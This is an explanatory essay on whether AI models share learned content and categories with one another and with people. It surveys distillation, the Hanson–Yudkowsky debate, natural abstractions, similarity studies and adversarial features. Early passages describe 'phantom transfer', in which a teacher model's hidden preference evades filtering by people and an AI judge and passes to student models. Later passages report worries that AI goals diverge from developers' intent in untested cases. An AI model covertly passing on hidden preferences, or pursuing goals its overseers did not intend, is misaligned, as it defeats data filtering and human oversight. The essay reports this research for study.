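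Transfer between different models is much easier when the student trains on the teacher's probabilities. In one set of tests, Tang and colleagues had student models write ordinary text and trained them on the probabilities that a teacher that preferred bears gave to each possible next word. The preference passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. With this method, however, the teacher can raise the probability of "bear" even where the word never appears in the text. When the researchers left animal names out of a related test between two sizes of Pythia, transfer from the smaller model to the larger one almost disappeared.

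Ordinary meaning may also explain a form of cross-model transfer called phantom transfer, which Andrew Draganov and colleagues reported in 2026. Their teacher model favoured something such as the United Kingdom, and it answered everyday requests instead of continuing lists of numbers. The researchers removed answers that mentioned the subject or that another AI model judged suspicious, but students from other model families still picked up the preference. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining answers, which people and AI judges could often identify by reading them. Phantom transfer would then be ordinary learning from imperfectly filtered text.

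Content therefore transfers between different models most easily in a form that both already use, such as words or word probabilities. Content that depends on the details of one model's weights transfers easily to copies of that model but only weakly to other models.

### How to score the 2008 claim

People who scored the 2008 debate's predictions in 2023 disagreed about this one. Those who favoured Hanson argued that AIs did not represent what they learned in incompatible ways after all. They pointed out that designs had converged on neural networks, and on transformers in particular, as his argument about standards implied. Developers routinely built on pretrained networks and connected language models to image networks. They could even average two fine-tuned versions of an image generator and get a sensible result.

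Yudkowsky's supporters replied that developers mostly trained each new model from scratch and threw away what the old one had learned. They thought that training on each other's text was almost the only way two separately trained language models could improve each other. They were unimpressed by weight averaging because it requires models to share a starting point, which excludes most pairs of large models.

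The two sides counted different things and differed over what counts as sharing. Reuse is almost everywhere among AI products, because a single base model can have thousands of descendants, but developers of new base models usually begin with random weights and a corpus, as claim (e) says. Copying weights transfers everything a model has learned without any translation, since the copy represents it in the same way as the original. Copying therefore fits well with the economy Hanson expected, in which builders use each other's work, but it does not test Yudkowsky's doubt that minds which had learned separately could trade what they had learned.

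Distillation is the hardest case to classify. The new system imports data and does its own learning, as Yudkowsky predicted, but the data contain what another AI has already learned. In 2008 he contrasted databases of chess games with what earlier programs had learned about chess. A teacher model's written explanations of its moves would be both data and learned content.

In 2023, one sceptic suggested a clearer test, which was to train one transformer on text that includes one fact and another on text that includes a different fact, then try to get both facts into one of the models. If the two started from different random weights, averaging those models' weights would probably ruin both. The first model could instead generate text stating its fact, and the second could train on that text. This would work, but the two sides would still disagree about whether the models had shared anything.

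## Do AI systems' categories match human ones?

AI systems could share categories that no person has, so agreement between them is weak evidence that their categories match human ones. People who want to instruct an AI, or to find out what it is thinking, need its categories to correspond to human words.

### The case for alien categories

Yudkowsky thought the single word "AI" misled people into expecting AIs to be alike. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, a June 2008 post, he wrote that a person may have more in common with a petunia than one AI design has with another. Humans all share one brain architecture, so he pictured them as a tiny dot in the space of possible minds. If specifying a mind's design can take up to a trillion bits, a claim about all minds has about 2 to the trillionth power chances to be false.

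The size of this space doesn't show where in it developers' systems will fall. Most leading language models are transformers trained on human text and could all lie in one small region. But his next argument applies even to an AI that people train on their own examples.

Bill Hibbard proposed that AIs learn to recognise happiness from human faces, voices and body language, and then take human happiness as their goal. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replied that examples never pick out a single category. For instance, there are 16 possible pictures made of four dots that are each black or white, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to divide those pictures into smiles and everything else. Each picture that a teacher labels halves the number of divisions that still fit. After ten labels, 64 divisions remain, which agree on the labelled pictures but differ on the other six. For black-and-white pictures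 of 256 by 256 dots, the number of possible categories is 2 to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, so no real set of examples could narrow them down to one.

Which of the remaining categories a learner adopts depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others. Yudkowsky illustrated how this can go wrong with a story that he said might not be true. Army researchers trained a network to detect camouflaged tanks, and it correctly classified photographs they had held back for testing. It then failed the Pentagon's tests because the researchers' tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise clouds. Similarly, an AI that had learned "smile" from photographs might also apply it to tiny molecular smiley faces. Yudkowsky thought people reject that at once because "smile" here is an unnatural category, whose boundary "depends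 sensitively on your complicated values".

The counting argument applies to children too, yet they learn what a smile is from far fewer examples than the argument seems to require. It shows that a learner needs the right bias, or a world in which some categories are much easier to learn than others, but not that AIs lack these.

Yudkowsky restated his view in 2022, two years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent English. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he called the AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and said that it doesn't build its thoughts from the concepts people use. He thought GPT-3's thinking was very likely "nothing that would translate well into comprehensible human thinking", even if someone could see past the numbers inside the model. He also argued that words "only trace our real thoughts".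 Since no dataset contains the thoughts themselves, he doubted that imitating human writing alone could produce a powerful system.

The same list gives a reason to expect agreement about facts. Wrong beliefs produce wrong predictions, so training corrects them. Yudkowsky thought nothing similar corrects an AI's goals if they match what its developers want only in the cases the developers test.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, applies the idea to motives. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay responding to the book, describes the concern that AIs grown through machine learning will be "too alien to be safe". However, an AI could have alien motives without having alien categories, because it could understand kindness exactly as people do and not care about it.

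### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, one of the two researchers who proved the theorem about natural latents, expects that other minds would also find most human categories. He set out this natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). For example, a gear contains a vast number of atoms, but only its angle of rotation affects the rest of the gearbox. A mind predicting the gearbox therefore needs the angle and can ignore nearly everything else.

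Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three claims: (1) most physical systems have a short summary that contains everything relevant to things far away from them, (2) these summaries are the categories people use in everyday thought and language, and (3) many kinds of mind learn approximately the same summaries. The evidence that networks agree with each other bears on the third claim, but the second, about human categories, could still be false. The later review *Natural Abstractions* wrote out proofs of several of the theoretical results and criticised the programme's progress and methods.

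A reader's comment on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gives a different reason for optimism. A system that has to predict the English captions of pictures must learn to sort pictures as English speakers do, so it would learn human categories even if nothing in nature favoured them. Yudkowsky's point about words limits this argument, because the system needs only categories that help it predict what people write, and some of those may be its own.

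The same reader doubted the strong form of Wentworth's hypothesis because people have nearly identical brains, yet their languages, cultures and academic fields divide things up differently. Some ancient cultures, for example, had no concept of zero. Another comment described traditional Polynesian navigators, who follow a voyage by imagining a third island and tracking its position against the stars. Some anthropologists thought the island was an emergency refuge, although it sometimes didn't exist. Another comment contrasted the concept of "tree", which depends mostly on trees, with that of "justice", which probably also depends on human social instincts and how they evolved.

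Wentworth replied that minds needn't all use the same abstractions. People on a tropical island, for example, may never think about snow. But he claimed that natural abstractions are discrete, so two people's intuitive concepts of snow can't differ by an arbitrarily small amount. If he is right, a few examples are enough to show which concept someone means. This would answer the counting argument, because a learner would have to choose among a limited number of natural categories instead of every possible one. The navigators are a useful test because their categories were real obstacles to understanding, but anthropologists eventually worked them out.

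In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guessed that he and Yudkowsky differed about AI mostly because they disagreed about whether its categories would match human ones. He thought Yudkowsky was about 10–20% likely to be basically right. In that case, he thought, people could not get an AI to follow instructions reliably, because it could not represent what the words meant. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would apply its own idea of "humans", and might replace people with something that fitted that idea but needed fewer resources.

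Yudkowsky's reply was much milder than his 2022 list. He expected an AI's ontology to have "some noticeable alignments to human ontology" where the AI only predicts the natural world, and he would not be surprised to find that it had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected less agreement about possible actions, and least about reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. One example is "easy to understand", since what is easy depends on who is trying. An AI without anything like effort might have no such category. He also considered human values heavily reflective. Another reply listed "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that are not reflective, so AIs and people should share the category "apple".

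### Which object is the odd one out?

Psychologists can find the categories behind people's judgements by showing them three objects and asking which is the odd one out. Du, Fu and colleagues gave this task to two AI models in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024). ChatGPT-3.5 received the objects' names and definitions, while Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures. The researchers collected about 4.7 million judgements from each model, covering 1,854 objects, and compared them with the same number from people who had seen pictures.

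A program then gives each object a list of weights, none of them negative, on a small number of dimensions. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their weights, as in the fruit example. With objects *i*, *j* and *k*, the probability that someone pairs *i* with *j* and leaves out *k* is

*p* = *e*^(*s*ᵢⱼ) / (*e*^(*s*ᵢⱼ) + *e*^(*s*ᵢₖ) + *e*^(*s*ⱼₖ))

where *s* is the similarity. Suppose the dimensions are "food" and "red", and the weights are (1.5, 1) for a red apple, (1.5, 0) for a pear and (0, 1.5) for a red car. The car is then the odd one out 63% of the time, the pear 30% and the apple 7%. For someone who ignored colour, the car would be the odd one out 83% of the time. The program works backwards from millions of such choices to the weights that best predict them, and researchers name each dimension by looking at the objects with the highest weights.

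Earlier work had found 66 dimensions in the human judgements, so Du and colleagues kept 66 for each model. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), which uses the human dimensions to make multimodal models judge more as people do, lists "metallic or artificial", "food-related", "valuable or precious" and "red" among them.

| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
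|---|---|---|---|
| New choices that the system's own dimensions predicted (chance 33%) | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Highest rate possible, given how inconsistent the choices were | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects placed in the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions with a close human match (correlation above 0.4) | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | |
| Dimensions needed per object to explain most choices | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |

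People and both models had dimensions for animals, food, technology and transport. People also had dimensions for white, red, black and tubular things, which the models lacked. The models had separate dimensions for vegetables, headwear and livestock, while people seemed to treat vegetables as food. Some of these differences come from the test. ChatGPT read a general definition of each object, which might not include the pictured object's colour, and Du and colleagues found that more detailed descriptions brought a language model closer to people. Both models are also several generations old.

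An image network trained without text can judge similarity less like a human does. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, studied VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They simulated 20 million odd-one-out choices by pairing the two pictures in each set of three whose internal vectors were most similar. The network's similarities correlated with human ones at 0.55. Most of the dimensions underlying human choices concerned what things are, while far more of the network's concerned how things look, or mixed the two. This visual bias was smaller in CLIP, which had learned from captions as well as pictures, so language may be one way that networks learn human categories.

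The closest pairs of dimensions had correlations of up to 0.80, but even similar ones could have different boundaries. One of the network's dimensions looked like "animal", but it gave low values to some pictures of animals and high values to some pictures of cages and mesh. Perhaps cages often appear in photographs of animals, as clouds did in the photographs of tanks. The network and the human participants also often made the same choice for different reasons, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that they used the same categories.

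### What a model can learn about the senses from text

If AI systems learn human categories from text, they should match people least well on things people know mainly through their senses. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared how people and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, represent 4,442 words. The models were close to people on properties such as emotion but less close on sensory and motor ones. GPT-4 matched people better than GPT-3.5 did, which the study linked to its additional training on images, and some of the gain extended to touch.

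Yet text contains a surprising amount of information about the senses. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to rate how similar two stimuli were, using pairs from six datasets of perception experiments. The models' ratings correlated with people's in all six. The colour ratings reproduced the colour wheel, which runs from red through orange, yellow, green and blue to purple and back to red. The pitch ratings produced a spiral on which notes an octave apart lie close together.

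*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* suggests why this is possible. It found that people's similarity judgements have much the same structure in vision and in language, and that representations from language models predicted that structure best. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) also found that language models' representations predicted human judgements and matched patterns of brain activity. The models formed these representations while working out which concept a description referred to.

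These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing in a language model would translate well into human terms. They are weaker evidence about the categories a model uses in its own processing, because a model that learned from human writing could predict which object a person would call the odd one out without using the same categories itself. Du and colleagues tested this by comparing models' answers with their internal vectors for 48 objects. For Qwen2-VL, the correlation with human similarities was 0.70 for the model's answers and 0.42 for distances between its vectors. For Llama 3.1, a text-only model, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. Qwen's answers therefore matched human judgments considerably better than its vector distances did, though a simple distance may miss some of what the vectors contain.

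None of these tests covers the categories that Yudkowsky singled out in 2024. He expected agreement on everyday objects. A model's rating of how emotional a word is shows what the model has learned about people, but not how it represents its own plans or difficulties.

### Good and bad examples of a category

People see some members of a category as more typical than others. For example, they consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested whether models make the same distinctions within categories, as well as whether they share the categories themselves. They used classic psychology studies from the 1970s in which people rated how typical 1,049 items were of 34 categories, such as furniture, fruit and clothing.

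Researchers sorted the items' vectors from more than 40 models into as many groups as people had used, then measured how well the two groupings matched, from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for a perfect match. The average was about 0.45 for the vectors that models look up for each word before processing it, and about 0.55 at the best layer. BERT-large, which has only 340 million weights, scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, which are older than BERT, nearly matched the best scores of recent models, so much of the human grouping can be recovered from simple statistics about which words occur together.

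The models matched human judgments of typicality, such as how typical a robin is of birds, far less well. For most models, the correlation between people's ratings and the items' positions within a category was below 0.2. Shani and colleagues concluded that models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss their finer structure. However, they calculated these correlations from the vectors a model looks up for each word, before its layers process them. A model might still rank birds much as people do if prompted to.

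They also argue that models and people organise categories for different purposes. They gave each grouping a cost:

*L* = *I* + *β* × *D*

*I* is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item is meant, *D* is the average squared distance of an item's vector from the centre of its group, and *β* sets how much *D* counts. With eight items, two groups of four give 1 bit, and four groups of two give 2 bits. Smaller groups raise *I* but usually lower *D*, because their members are more alike. Models' groupings had lower combined scores than human ones, which Shani and colleagues took to mean that models compress more aggressively, while people keep distinctions that are useful in other ways.

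The comparison favours the models because *k*-means, the method that sorted their vectors into groups, works by making *D* small, whereas people developed their categories without regard to those vectors. Human groupings would probably score worse on this formula even if a model's vectors reflected human judgements quite closely. The result is good evidence that human categories aren't the tightest clusters in a model's space, but weaker evidence that the model lacks those categories.

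### Chess concepts that grandmasters learned

A comparison with human judgements can find only categories that people already have. To look for others, researchers need a system that is better than people at something, and AlphaZero is better at chess. Its network contains many human chess concepts, but Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for ones that human players lacked. Their method, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, went roughly as follows:

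1. They found positions where AlphaZero clearly preferred one line of play to the alternatives. They then looked for a direction in its internal state that was higher along the preferred line than along the others. Each such direction was a candidate concept.
2. They kept the candidates that AlphaZero's own games explained better than human games did.
3. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept if this student improved on new positions of the same kind.
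4. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

All four grandmasters did better on the new positions after learning from examples, without being given names or definitions for AlphaZero's concepts. This is the clearest case of people acquiring a category from a machine, though four players are a small sample and practice with this kind of puzzle may explain some of the improvement. Because the third step removed any concept that another network could not easily learn, the experiment can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people cannot learn.

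### Image features that people do not see

Some categories may be harder to teach because people can barely perceive what they are based on. A change to a photograph that is too small for a person to notice can make a network call a dog a cat, and the same change often fools other networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that such changes alter real patterns that people don't use but that predict the right label in ordinary photographs.

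For two categories labelled +1 and −1, they called a feature *f* useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive, where *x* is a picture and *y* its label. The feature is robust if the average stays positive even when each picture gets the small change that lowers *y* × *f*(*x*) the most. Suppose dogs are labelled +1 and cats −1, and a feature that detects a faint texture equals +0.1 for every dog and −0.1 for every cat. The feature predicts the label perfectly, but shifting its value by 0.2, a change no one would notice in the picture, reverses the prediction.

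To test whether networks can classify images using patterns that people overlook, researchers slightly altered small photographs so that a trained network put them in the wrong category, then relabelled them to match its mistake. A person would see a dog labelled "cat". The researchers trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It was right 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, each category always received the label of the next one, and the new network was still right 44% of the time. Because the visible content in that version was consistently misleading, the network could have learned the correct categories only from the patterns that people overlook.

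This is close to a category that machines share and people lack, but later studies weakened both parts of that description. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), by Ang Li and colleagues, found that these patterns were of little use to networks that learned in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of pictures. Networks may therefore share the patterns only when they are trained to sort pictures into labelled categories. Also in 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two slightly altered versions of one picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the same version as the networks more often than chance, even when the changes were very small, which suggests that human vision picks up a little of the same information.

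### New words for models' concepts

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people should invent words for categories they don't share with machines. People would use some of these words to teach human concepts to a model and others to learn the model's concepts. Researchers who use only familiar words may mistake a model's category for the nearest human one.

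A follow-up by Hewitt and colleagues, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), did this with language models. They added a new word to a model's vocabulary and trained only that word's vector, using examples of one kind of answer, such as very short or flattering ones. When a request included the word, the model then gave answers of that kind. The researchers also asked the model what the word meant, and tested its explanation by putting it in a request in place of the word to see whether it had the same effect.

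Some explanations worked although they made little sense to people. For instance, the word "lack" led a model to give shorter answers. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. A model can thus associate an English word with an effect that no English speaker would expect. But in this case only the label was alien to people. The researchers had chosen the concept behind it, a short answer, which everyone understands.

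Researchers who study the inside of networks usually name a feature after what its strongest examples have in common. This can mislead them, as when the name "animal" fitted the top pictures for one of Mahner and colleagues' dimensions but left out the cages and mesh. A feature that fits no familiar word may also look meaningless when it is only unfamiliar. In both cases, researchers can study examples with high, middling and low values, as the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's lines, and give the category a new name if no existing one fits. They then need evidence that they have understood the category. For the grandmasters, the evidence was that they found better moves. Someone learning a category from a language model could try to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new texts.
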